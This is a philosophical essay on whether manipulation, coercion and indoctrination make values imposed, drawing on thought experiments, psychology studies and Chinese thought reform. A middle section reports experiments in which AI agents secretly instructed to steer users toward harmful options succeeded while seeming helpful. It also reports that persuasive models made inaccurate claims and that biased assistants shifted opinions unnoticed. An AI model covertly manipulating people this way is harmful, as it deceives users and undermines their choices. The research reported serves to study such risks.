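A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as hypnosis does in films. The pension scheme fits this fairly well, because the default has most effect on employees who never think about it. Mike's guilt trip doesn't fit, because Janice thinks about what he says. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as a bypass. That covers the guilt trip, but it also covers the photographs, and even dressing up for a job interview or asking a bully to imagine being bullied. Some manipulators also need their victims to reason well. A politician with no religious beliefs may quote the Bible so that devout voters will think he shares their faith and reasonably infer that he shares their priorities.

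Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of *trickery*. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes this as the most influential account but rejects it. Noggle starts from the idea that mental states have ideals. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to whatever matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Iago knows that Othello has no reason to be jealous and makes him jealous anyway. The health department presumably thinks that smokers ought to be frightened, so its photographs don't count as manipulation, and neither does a pension default that misleads nobody. But the account also clears Mike, who in Barnhill's story sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents.

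Some philosophers avoid this result by using objective standards, so that Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is in fact excessive. But this requires deciding how much guilt she should feel about a holiday in New York, and people who disagree about what children owe their parents will disagree about whether Mike manipulated her. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to work out which changes of value to trust, because they may need to know which values are right before they can apply the definition.

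Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulation is *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The pension default may qualify, if employees don't realise how strongly it steers them. The photographs don't, and neither does the guilt trip, since Janice can see what her father is doing. Klenk gives another counterexample, which is closer to a change of values. Zaire works in online marketing and has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

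Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices it, even though the manipulator has done the same thing. Governments would then have an excuse to leave manipulators alone and tell the public to stay alert.

His own view is close to that of Moti Gorin, who defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to Klenk, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. What matters is the manipulator's *indifference* to showing her reasons. (He used to call this carelessness, but dropped the word because, as Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it made people think of lazy manipulators when many of them plan very carefully.)

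Klenk counts Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, presumably because Mike would have said whatever kept Janice at home. On his definition, whether the photographs are manipulative depends on why the health department chose them. If it wanted smokers to grasp a danger they only half believed in, it didn't manipulate them. If it chose whatever scored best in trials, and would have used any other picture that worked better, it did manipulate them, even though the photographs are accurate. The pension default is manipulative on this view even if the employer wants the staff to have a decent old age, because the employer didn't choose it to show them why they should save. Klenk doesn't think this makes the default wrong. Parents often influence small children in the same way, and he suspects that this is often permissible.

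Defenders often say that such defaults can't be manipulative because every form has to have some default. Noggle answers with the example of a man on a packed underground train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

None of these definitions deals well with plain pressure. A doctor may make it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug, and she may take it to stay on good terms with him, though nobody has tricked her or hidden anything. Many philosophers say that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, but Noggle objects that joining them with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. The friends who would have dropped Ruth were exerting pressure, and enough pressure becomes coercion.

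Definitions that depend on what the manipulator thinks have a further problem when we use them to judge values. Suppose a paid consultant will say anything to turn the public against factory farming. His trials show that an accurate film about the farms works best, so he uses that. He doesn't care whether it reveals any reasons, so he counts as a manipulator under Klenk's definition. But a viewer who watches the film, checks the facts and gives up meat has no special cause to distrust her new value. Conversely, a sincere preacher who thinks he is offering excellent reasons may wear people down until they can't think straight. Klenk allows for this by saying that his definition covers manipulative *action*, and that *being* manipulated needs a separate account.

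Whether a value is imposed depends on what happened to the person who holds it. So the most useful definition of manipulation here is based on a fault in the victim's thinking or feeling, whatever the influencer intended. This definition also suits cases where nobody intended anything. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how to judge cases where a machine misleads people with no identifiable human intention behind it. Selection among ideas can also produce manipulation without a manipulator. The definition still requires a way to recognise faults. False beliefs, exhaustion, and an inability to consider alternatives are easy to recognise without settling any dispute about values, but excessive guilt is not.

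### Professor Plum's four murders

Derk Pereboom's best-known argument concerns a manipulated man whose thinking has no obvious fault. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He isn't in the grip of an irresistible desire, he wants to have the desire he acts on, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough. He often behaves morally when it costs him little. He therefore meets the usual conditions that *compatibilists* set for free will. (Compatibilists think that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.) Pereboom tells the story four times:

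1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, from moment to moment, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and haven't interfered since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way, before he was old enough to do anything about it.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where the laws of nature and the distant past determine everything that happens.

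Pereboom's first premise is that Plum isn't responsible for the murder in case 1. His second is that no two consecutive cases differ in any way that affects responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. Pereboom adds that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did. If determinism is true, this applies to everyone.

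One could make the same argument about whether Plum's selfish values are his own. If it succeeded, there would be no point in looking for disqualifiers.

Michael McKenna gives the *hard-line* reply, which is to reject the first premise. He works backwards from case 4, arguing that it is far from obvious that an ordinary murderer isn't responsible. If the differences between the cases don't matter, it isn't obvious in case 1 either. McKenna sees no way to rule out that someone could artificially produce the causes that make a person responsible. Frankfurt took the hard line in only some cases. He thought that constant tampering clearly makes someone unfree, but that a person may be free if a manipulator gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone. This would put the crucial difference between cases 1 and 2.

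Mele's reply is *soft-line*. He agrees that Plum isn't responsible in case 1 but denies that everyone else lacks responsibility for the same reason. The manipulators may have bypassed Plum's control over his own values in a way that ordinary causes don't, which would violate the historical condition. Mele also doubts that determinism explains the verdict. Suppose the neuroscientists' equipment has a small chance of failing, in which case Plum would collapse and do nothing. It is then not determined that he will kill Ms White, but if the equipment works and he kills her, he still doesn't seem responsible.

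McKenna has to accept that a man under remote control may be responsible for murder, and Mele needs to say exactly where in the series responsibility comes back, which is hard because Pereboom made the steps small. Their disagreement matters less for changes of value than for responsibility for murder. In cases 2 and 3, someone has arranged Plum's reasoning from the start, so he has no earlier adult values for the manipulation to override. Beth had such values, and they give her a complaint against the dean even if earlier causes determined them too.

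### What people object to in manipulation

Pereboom's argument relies on how people react to stories like Plum's, so it matters what they are reacting to. Incompatibilists think people are responding to the fact that the victim isn't the ultimate source of his actions, while many compatibilists think they are responding to the damage manipulation does to his mind. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Chandra Sripada (2011) tried to find out which by asking ordinary people.

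In the first of two studies, 240 people read about Bill, who sees Mrs White jogging in the park, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her, and wholeheartedly approves of having done it. Half of them read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who hated Mrs White, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his upbringing so that he would want her dead. The other half read that another family adopted Bill just before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate her by chance. Among those who read the chance version, 91% agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read the indoctrination version.

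Sripada also asked about two kinds of damage. *Corrupted information* included Bill not knowing the truth about Mrs White or not having learned of non-violent ways to act. *Deep self discordance* meant that the murder didn't reflect who Bill was deep down. People who saw more damage judged Bill less free. In Sripada's statistical model, these two judgements accounted for 82% of the difference Dr Z made, and the rest was not statistically significant.

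Perhaps these people had misunderstood the story and assumed Dr Z had raised Bill in total ignorance. So Sripada gave another 120 people the indoctrination story with an added paragraph saying Bill had learned right from wrong like anyone else and knew the truth about Mrs White. This time 66% thought he acted freely. Average agreement that he suffered from corrupted information fell from 63% to 30%, but agreement about his deep self fell only from 38% to 32%.

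The second study matters more, because the statistics from the first can't show which judgement came first. Someone who has decided that Bill isn't free may then agree that the real Bill didn't want to kill anyone, to explain that verdict. The second study changed the story itself by adding the paragraph, and many more people called Bill free. Still, 66% is well below 91%. Sripada attributes the remaining gap to people who suspected that the murder went against Bill's deep self, but some may have disliked Dr Z's involvement and used their answer to express that.

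Polls can't settle whether Bill is free, but they suggest that a definition of manipulation based on faults in the victim's mind is close to what bothers people about it. They also suggest that people are fairly tolerant of a manipulator who leaves his victim well informed and at peace with himself, which can be done with an argument.

### Persuasion that would work for anything

Carlsmith suggests a test, which he credits to discussion with Carl Shulman. If persuasion would have worked whatever its content, that counts against it. An orator who could have talked his audience into anything gives them a poor reason to believe what he did talk them into. The same is true of a pattern of coloured dots that could implant any conviction in whoever looked at it.

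A realist can explain this easily. If the orator would have succeeded whether or not he was right, his success isn't evidence that he was right. Carlsmith notes that anti-realists can't say this about basic values. They might still say that the audience has learned nothing about the options, since it would have been just as enthusiastic about the opposite.

But love of one's hometown fails the test too. People who grow up in Leeds tend to become attached to Leeds, and most of them would have become attached to Hull if they had grown up there. Few people would call this brainwashing, or think less of a woman's love for her brother because she would have loved a different brother just as much.

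One repair is to apply the test only to values that people believe they have discovered. A woman can love Leeds without thinking it better than Hull. But if she thought Leeds was the finest city in Europe, and would have said the same about Hull, we would have good reason to doubt her. The repaired test is still harsh, because many people hold religious and moral convictions that they would not have held if they had grown up elsewhere, and most of them don't regard these as just local attachments.

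Another of Shulman's examples falls somewhere in between. Suppose a machine produces bliss, and its users regularly come to regard time in it as the highest good because it sends such strong reward signals to their brains. They may be learning how good bliss is, which they couldn't have known beforehand. But if the same signals would have made them equally devoted to counting bricks, their devotion is better evidence of the signals' strength than of bliss's value. However, travel, good food and falling in love also work partly through reward, and Carlsmith stipulates that the machine does nothing different in kind.

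The test also lets some bad influences through, because an idea may take hold of people through its specific content, which no other idea could replace. Carlsmith worries that anyone who tried to acquire "full information" would encounter ideas like this, which could reprogram an incautious reader, and he gives a novel as an example.

### The novel that makes people selfish

The novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care about other people only when it serves their own interests. It contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. Suppose that Clare, who gives a fifth of her salary to charity and thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would convert her too. Once converted, she would think the book had shown her the truth. Carlsmith asks whether her idealized self should have read it.

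There is a good case that the book offers insight. Clare may never have seriously imagined a life in which she put herself first. Novels are one of the main ways people learn what other lives are like, and on Sobel's view, idealization should make people better acquainted with their options. Refusing to open a truthful book because it might change her mind also looks like protecting a weak position. And if another novel regularly turned egoists into altruists without saying anything false, many people would want schools to teach it. Clare can't call that novel education and this one mind-hacking just because she prefers the other novel's effect.

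On the other hand, a book can mislead people without stating a falsehood, because its author chooses what to include. This one may describe in detail the house a man buys with the money he didn't give away, and never mention anyone the money could have helped. Noggle makes a similar point about nutrition labels, which are accurate but may lead shoppers to think about health at the expense of taste. The book's success rate is also a little suspicious. Readers who have led very different lives usually weigh the same considerations differently, so if nearly all of them end up as egoists, the book may be exploiting something they share, such as the wish for a respectable excuse to keep their money. But this isn't conclusive, since a sound mathematical proof also convinces nearly everyone who follows it.

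The definitions of manipulative action don't help Clare much, because the author's motives could differ without changing the effect on her. He may be a sincere egoist who chose every scene to show readers what he regards as good reasons, in which case he is neither a trickster nor indifferent, and he has hidden nothing. Or he may have written the same words to win a bet.

She would do better to check whether other readers can still explain what attracted them to altruism, in terms that altruists would recognise, and whether they consider evidence against their new view or just get annoyed. She could also give them a second novel, equally well written, about the people the first one left out. If most of them changed back, the first novel had probably persuaded them through what it omitted. If they always agreed with whichever novel they had read last, neither conversion would be worth much.

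Clare could learn a lot about the book in this way without first deciding whether egoism is correct. But suppose the converts remain thoughtful and open to argument, have read and admired the second novel, and are still egoists. Then the case for calling the book's effect mind-hacking is weak. Clare dislikes the value but has found no fault in the process that produced it. A realist might still say that the converts are wrong. On Carlsmith's view, it would be up to Clare whether to side with the self who reads the book or the one who refuses.

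### What experiments on AI persuasion measure

Nobody has written a novel that works this well, but researchers have begun to measure how much machines can influence people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized trial with 233 people. Each played a user seeking advice about either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one best for the user and three harmful. Participants rated the options on a ten-point scale before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

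All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received information about the user's personality. One tried to give unbiased help. The second had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, with points for succeeding. The third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the one given the list of techniques, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract has 62.3% and 35.8% for the manipulative and neutral agents.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. So the list of techniques made almost no difference to how often people switched. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative agent without the list called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned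 signs of an ulterior motive.

These are large effects, and at least some of the agents' methods would count as manipulation on nearly any definition. But the study measured preferences between fitness trackers. People presumably wanted a good tracker within their budget before and after the conversation, and the agent misled them about which one that was. They were in the position of Yudkowsky's Fred with his two boxes. The emotional scenarios come a little closer to values, but deciding to blame oneself for a quarrel is still mostly a mistake about how to deal with it. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers explained everything immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from the results whether the new preferences would have lasted.

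Political opinions look more promising. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), whose final version appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between participants' later ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

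The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by almost 12 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive conditions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

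The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. A listener who faces 25 factual claims in nine minutes can't check many of them, and some people may have treated the quantity as evidence. If so, the models were exploiting a fault in those people's thinking even when every claim was true.

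Shulman's test is relevant here too. The models argued for whatever position the researchers assigned them from a politically balanced list, and on average they moved people toward it. If a model moves someone ten points to the left on housing, and she knows it could have used the same method to move her to the right, she should give the change less weight. She shouldn't ignore it altogether, since she may also have learned some true things about housing.

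Even so, a ten-point change on such a scale isn't yet a change in deep values. Much of politics concerns means, and two people who care equally about tenants may disagree about rent control because they expect it to have different effects. The new opinions also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. That is impressive for one short chat, but a deep value ought to last longer, and to show up in what someone gives up for it and how she judges new cases. Ruth's change took years and altered how she saw her neighbours. An experiment on deep values would have to follow people for about as long, and if it worked, it would be hard to justify to them afterwards.

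The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of studies, most with the same limits. In one, AI systems moved people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. In another, on policy issues, texts by AI and by people had about the same effect, at 9 and 8 points respectively. The research it surveys found that AI could match human experts at writing persuasive texts. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI now does better than experts in written conversation.

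In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, about 1,500 people wrote about social media with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their own opinions moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. This resembles what happened to Ruth, on a small scale, because they also came to believe something partly by behaving as if they already did.

Outside the laboratory, there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. Persuasive messages are easy to produce, but it is hard to get people to read them, and those people usually hear from the other side too. However, tens of millions of people use AI companions, and some have become strongly emotionally dependent on them. A relationship that lasts for years seems likelier to change someone's values than a nine-minute conversation about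 housing, though it is also much harder to study.

AI can also move people towards the truth. In an experiment with 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories, a three-turn conversation with an AI reduced their belief by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. But Klenk warns that persuaders with good aims can still use manipulative means, and people's truer beliefs don't show how the AI changed their minds. It would help to test whether the same system could talk people into a conspiracy theory just as easily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have a limited understanding of whether AI is equally good at persuading people of true and false claims.

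## Coercion and indoctrination

A threat can apparently start a process that ends in conviction. Federal threats against the Mormon Church, for example, lay behind Ruth's change of heart. Coercion seems an unlikely source of new values because, unlike persuasion, it can succeed without changing anyone's mind. A passer-by will hand a robber her wallet without coming to think that he deserves it. His threat even relies on her values staying the same, since it works only if she wants to stay alive.

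### What counts as coercion

Modern discussions usually begin with an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis, which comes to this. P coerces Q into not doing something if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing it.
- P tells Q that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that would make doing it less attractive to her than not doing it.
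- Q believes him.
- Q doesn't do it, and part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

These conditions concern what Q does and why. She can meet all of them while her values stay exactly as they were.

Some ordinary offers also seem to meet these conditions. A travel agent who won't provide a holiday without payment attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money. Philosophers therefore distinguish threats, which would leave someone worse off than some baseline, from offers, which wouldn't. Nozick showed how hard it can be to choose the baseline with the example of a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave expects but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and surely he acts under coercion. Nozick let the victim's own preference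 decide between the two baselines. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the starting point for most later work, uses the moral baseline. In his view, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice except to give in.

On Wertheimer's test, whether Congress coerced the Mormons depends on whether men had a right to several wives. If they had no such right, prosecuting them left nobody worse off than they ought to be. People would therefore have to settle the argument about polygamy before applying the test. The objective accounts of manipulation have the same problem. To trace where a value came from, it is better to ask only whether threats or force left someone no acceptable alternative, regardless of who was in the right.

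Nozick's analysis covers only threats, so force has to be added. Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls the view that Nozick made dominant the "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with putting pressure on someone's will. Anderson prefers an older view, which he defends in *Coercion as enforcement*. It focuses on one person's power to stop another from acting, by violence or by threats backed by violence. This view suits the question of values better, because a jailer who decides when a prisoner sleeps and whom he talks to may change the prisoner's mind without threatening him.

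Ruth's case is on the border of coercion. She was not physically restrained, and philosophers don't usually count losing friends as coercion. John Stuart Mill was less sure, because he thought people might as well be in prison as be shut out of earning a living. In a small Utah town, the friends Ruth stood to lose may also have been her customers. But Mill did not expect such pressure to change what people thought. He wrote that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". If he was right, we would expect Ruth to have kept believing in plural marriage and hidden it.

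### From conduct to conviction

Thomas Aquinas thought the law should use force and fear on people who don't respond to words, so that they would get into the habit of behaving well and eventually become virtuous. Habit alone seems too weak to make someone virtuous. A driver who fastens her seat belt to avoid a fine may end up doing it without thinking, but she hasn't acquired a new value.

But a habit can put people where they will learn something. Suppose a restaurant owner in Alabama starts serving Black customers in 1964 only because the new Civil Rights Act requires it. Over ten years he gets to know many of them and becomes ashamed of having turned them away. The law coerced him into serving them, but he changed his mind because he got to know them. The owner across the street never gets to know his Black customers. He stops saying what he thinks of them because it is bad for business,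 and after some years he stops thinking it. He is in Ruth's position, while the first owner is closer to Ann's. So a value isn't imposed just because coercion is part of its history. It also depends on what happened between the threat and the change of mind.

The second owner may have been justifying his own behaviour to himself. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when two of their thoughts don't fit together. Someone who has publicly said the opposite of what he believes should feel it. But if he had a strong reason to say it, such as a large bribe or a frightening threat, that thought fits with what he said, and the discomfort should be smaller. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) wrote that the total dissonance depends on the ratio D/(D + C), where D stands for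 the thoughts that clash with having said it and C for the thoughts that fit. If D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a bigger bribe raises C to 12, the ratio falls to 0.25.

People can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe what they said. The theory therefore predicts that opinions will change most when the pressure was only just enough to make people speak. If this is true of threats, a tyrant who wants converts should use the mildest threat that will make people say what he wants.

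To test the prediction, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards the experimenter said that his usual assistant hadn't turned up, and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Twenty dollars then was worth more than two hundred today. The next participant was really a young woman working for the experimenters. Later, an interviewer who seemed to have nothing to do with the experiment asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

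Students who hadn't been asked to lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, which was not significantly different, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. This became one of the best-known results in psychology. But each group had only 20 students, after the researchers discarded 11 of the original 71. Some of the 11 had refused the money or told the woman the truth, and these may have been the students least likely to change their minds.

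### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. Dissonance theorists expected people who felt free to refuse to change their opinions more, since they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind in a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group.

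*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an improved version of that experiment, run with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the students read that their university was considering a fee increase. One group wrote arguments for the increase after a reminder that they could refuse. A second group was told to write arguments for it. A third, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Everyone then rated the increase on a nine-point scale.

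Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their opinions. Students who were free to refuse gave the fee increase an average rating of 2.60, compared with 2.66 for those who wrote on instruction and 2.14 for those who wrote about something else. Most of the students had also rated the idea at least a week earlier. Between the two ratings, support rose by 1.00 point among those with a choice, 0.97 among those without one, and 0.47 among those who wrote about something else.

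Arguing for something they don't believe seems to move people towards it, in this case by about half a point on a nine-point scale. Vaidis and colleagues found no support for the claim that gentle pressure converts people better than an order. They didn't repeat the experiment with the $1 and $20 payments, which might still replicate, but the theory behind it makes the same prediction about both experiments.

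It is also unclear whether dissonance explains the half point. Students who wrote in favour of higher fees felt more conflicted than the others. But among those with a choice, the ones who felt most conflicted liked the fees least, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort changed people's opinions. A simpler explanation is that people who have to think up arguments for something find some of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith already knew of this explanation from experiments in which people improvised speeches.

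If the simpler explanation is right, forced speech changes minds partly by making people consider reasons, which is objectionable mainly because they consider only one side's. The effect is also small, and most of the students still opposed higher fees a minute after arguing for them. Ruth, who mostly kept quiet, would have come up with few arguments against plural marriage. A regime that wanted to change her values in this way would have to make her argue for the new ones repeatedly and keep her from hearing counterarguments.

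### Confession in a Chinese prison

The Chinese Communists did almost exactly this. After they took power in 1949, they ran a programme called *thought reform* in universities, offices, prisons and special "revolutionary colleges". It combined confession of past wrongs with re-education, and American journalists soon called it brainwashing. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) describes long interviews in Hong Kong with 40 people who had been through it. Twenty-five were Westerners whom the authorities had just released from prison and expelled, and about half of these were missionaries. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied 15 American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons, some three to five years afterwards.

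A typical prisoner shared a cell with Chinese prisoners whose task was to make him confess. They shouted at him for hours, sometimes while he was in chains. Officials told a French doctor, whom Lifton calls Dr Vincent, that he wasn't a doctor and that his practice was a cover for spying. Prisoners had to denounce their friends, and each denunciation made it harder to turn back. According to Schein and colleagues, a prisoner could be guilty because of whom he knew, what he knew about China, or the family he came from. Saying he was innocent counted as a bad attitude, which was a further offence. Nobody in the cell would take his side, so he couldn't check his judgement against anyone else's.

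When a prisoner was close to collapse, his treatment often improved. One priest remembered being taken on Christmas Day to a sunlit room, where the judges gave him tea and cigarettes. They agreed that his treatment had been too harsh and asked him for a really good confession so that they could close his case. The philosopher David Zimmerman has argued that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it also prevents the other from getting something better. He imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while stopping anyone from building a boat. The judges' kindness was coercive in this way, because they controlled everything the priest lacked. But his gratitude was real, and Lifton thinks that such kindness turned prisoners into willing partners in their own reform.

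Some Americans left prison saying that they had been spies, that they had deserved their sentences and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of the released prisoners had committed the crimes they confessed to.

Few of these changes lasted. Schein and colleagues found that many prisoners had signed confessions without changing their views, and some came home hating Communism more than before. A very small number had grafted Communist attitudes onto their old ones, but they began to have doubts within a few weeks to a year, as they checked what they had learned in prison against other information. The new attitudes persisted in another very small group, whose members worried more about the poor, cared less about money and success, and were highly critical of the American economic system. But they joined no Communist group, and their politics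 were no further left than those of many Americans who had never been to China.

Lifton visited many of his Western subjects again three or four years later. He judged that only one of the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was a truly successful convert. Most of the rest were more critical of Communism than before their arrest. Lifton believed that thought reform had left unconscious traces in all of them, especially guilt and fear. That is plausible after years in such a prison, but people can fear their former captors without sharing their values.

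The results from the Korean War were similar. Edgar Schein, an army psychologist, interviewed American prisoners of war when they were released in 1953. He concluded that their Chinese captors got a good deal of collaboration by breaking up the prisoners' social ties, but that attempts to indoctrinate them had little effect.

These studies leave open whether coercion can really change values, because the people in them had got out. Lifton points out that his Chinese subjects were all thought reform failures, because the successes had no reason to flee to Hong Kong. The Americans went home during the Cold War, when a man who praised Mao could expect to lose friends and perhaps his job. Schein and colleagues thought that new attitudes would last only if the people around the former prisoner supported them. If so, some of the Americans may have dropped their Communist views much as Ruth dropped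 plural marriage.

The studies suggest that beliefs produced by coercion last only if the coercion continues or something replaces it. Most of the prisoners' new beliefs did not last after their release. The people whose disapproval changed Ruth's mind were still her neighbours twenty years later, so she was never free of the pressure.

### The man on the doorstep

One of the Americans in *Coercive Persuasion* had resisted for two years without feeling guilty about anything. Then he remembered a morning in November 1948, when he and a companion stepped out of a friend's house and found a man dead of starvation on the doorstep. He realized that he had mainly felt annoyed at having his day spoiled. He came to see himself as selfish, and said that his struggle to change had continued after his release.

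This looks like moral insight. The memory was apparently genuine, the fault was real, and his cellmates had not made up the dead man. An idealizing subjectivist might well want his idealized self to remember that morning. But the same self-examination led him to talk about his "espionage activities", though he had never been a spy in any ordinary sense. His cellmates would have welcomed any confession that made him feel guilty enough, so we can't tell from his conviction which parts were true.

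He could sort them out only after he left. In America he could ask whether a student who chats to a diplomat is a spy, and ask himself whether he had really been annoyed about the dead man. If he still cared about the poor once nobody was rewarding him for it, there would be as much reason to call that concern his own as to call Elsa's love of jazz hers after she left the cult.

### Ruth's daughter

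Suppose Ruth has a daughter, Esther, born in 1900. Nobody threatens Esther. Her mother and her Sunday-school teachers tell her that plural marriage is wrong, and she grows up agreeing with them. If this value is imposed, the fault must lie in how they taught her. Philosophers of education have mostly looked for what turns teaching into *indoctrination* in one of four places: the content, the method, the teacher's intention or the outcome.

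Antony Flew emphasized content. He thought indoctrinators teach doctrines, beliefs that are false or not known to be true, as if they were established facts. This explains why parents worry more about lessons in religion and politics than about lessons in French. But teachers can also indoctrinate people with the truth. A biology teacher might make her class chant that only idiots doubt evolution, and punish anyone who asks for the evidence, leaving her pupils with a true belief they are unable to think about.

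Defining indoctrination as teaching by non-rational methods, such as repetition, ridicule and appeals to authority, would cover ordinary childcare, since everyone who looks after small children uses some of these methods. A parent who tells a two-year-old not to bite relies on authority and repetition because the child wouldn't understand an argument. The definition would also miss a clever indoctrinator who uses only arguments but leaves out the good ones on the other side.

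John White suggested in 1967 that indoctrination depends on intention. An indoctrinator wants the child to hold a belief in such a way that nothing will shake it. By this test, the parent of the two-year-old isn't indoctrinating him as long as she hopes he will come to understand why biting is wrong. But neither is a Sunday-school teacher who sincerely thinks she is helping Esther to think for herself, yet goes pale and changes the subject whenever Esther asks why her grandmother saw nothing wrong with plural marriage. If Esther learns never to ask, the teacher's good intentions haven't protected her. People who were themselves indoctrinated probably often teach like this.

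That leaves the outcome, which matters most for deciding whether Esther's value is imposed. But a closed mind isn't always the result of indoctrination. A teacher might give a fair lesson on eating meat, with good arguments on both sides, after which one boy becomes a fanatical vegetarian who won't listen to anybody. He wouldn't have become closed-minded without the lesson, but his teacher didn't indoctrinate him. Teaching counts as indoctrination only if it is the kind that tends to close minds.

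Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena defended an account along these lines in 2009. They held that the harm of indoctrination is closed-mindedness in which people are so emotionally attached to a belief that they cannot or will not give due regard to reasons against it. By this standard, Father Simon looks more like a victim of indoctrination than the other prisoners do. Lifton thought Simon kept his convictions partly by narrowing his focus and avoiding anything that might unsettle them.

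It is hard to decide how much regard opposing views are due. Most people today would refuse to spend an evening considering whether slavery might be all right, and few besides a defender of slavery would call them closed-minded. Saying that they have nothing to learn from him doesn't settle the matter, because Esther's teacher would say the same about polygamists. It is more useful to ask what people can still do. Someone who opposes slavery can usually say why, describe what its defenders believed without caricature, and respond to a point she has never heard before. If she panics or gets angry at the question, and can only repeat what she was taught, it's fair to suspect indoctrination, even though she is right about slavery.

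Rebecca Taylor argued in 2017 that accounts like Callan and Arena's focus too much on one teacher and one pupil, and that indoctrination is usually the work of a whole social system. Esther's teacher may answer questions honestly, but the textbook may leave out the polygamists' side, her friends may laugh at it, and the library may have nothing by anyone who believed it. Each would do little harm alone, but together they could make the other view unthinkable. This fits the evidence from the prisons, where no single cellmate could have done much. It also means that a society can indoctrinate its children even if no individual is to blame.

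### Everyone's first values

Esther never agreed to any of this, but no child agrees to her upbringing. Parents teach children to be kind, to work hard or to fear God long before the children can weigh reasons for or against, and they use methods that would be outrageous if used on an adult. If a value counts as imposed whenever other people instilled it without consent and by non-rational means, then everyone's first values are imposed, and so are the values they later built on them. This test would disqualify every value, so it can't help anyone choose between Ann and Ruth.

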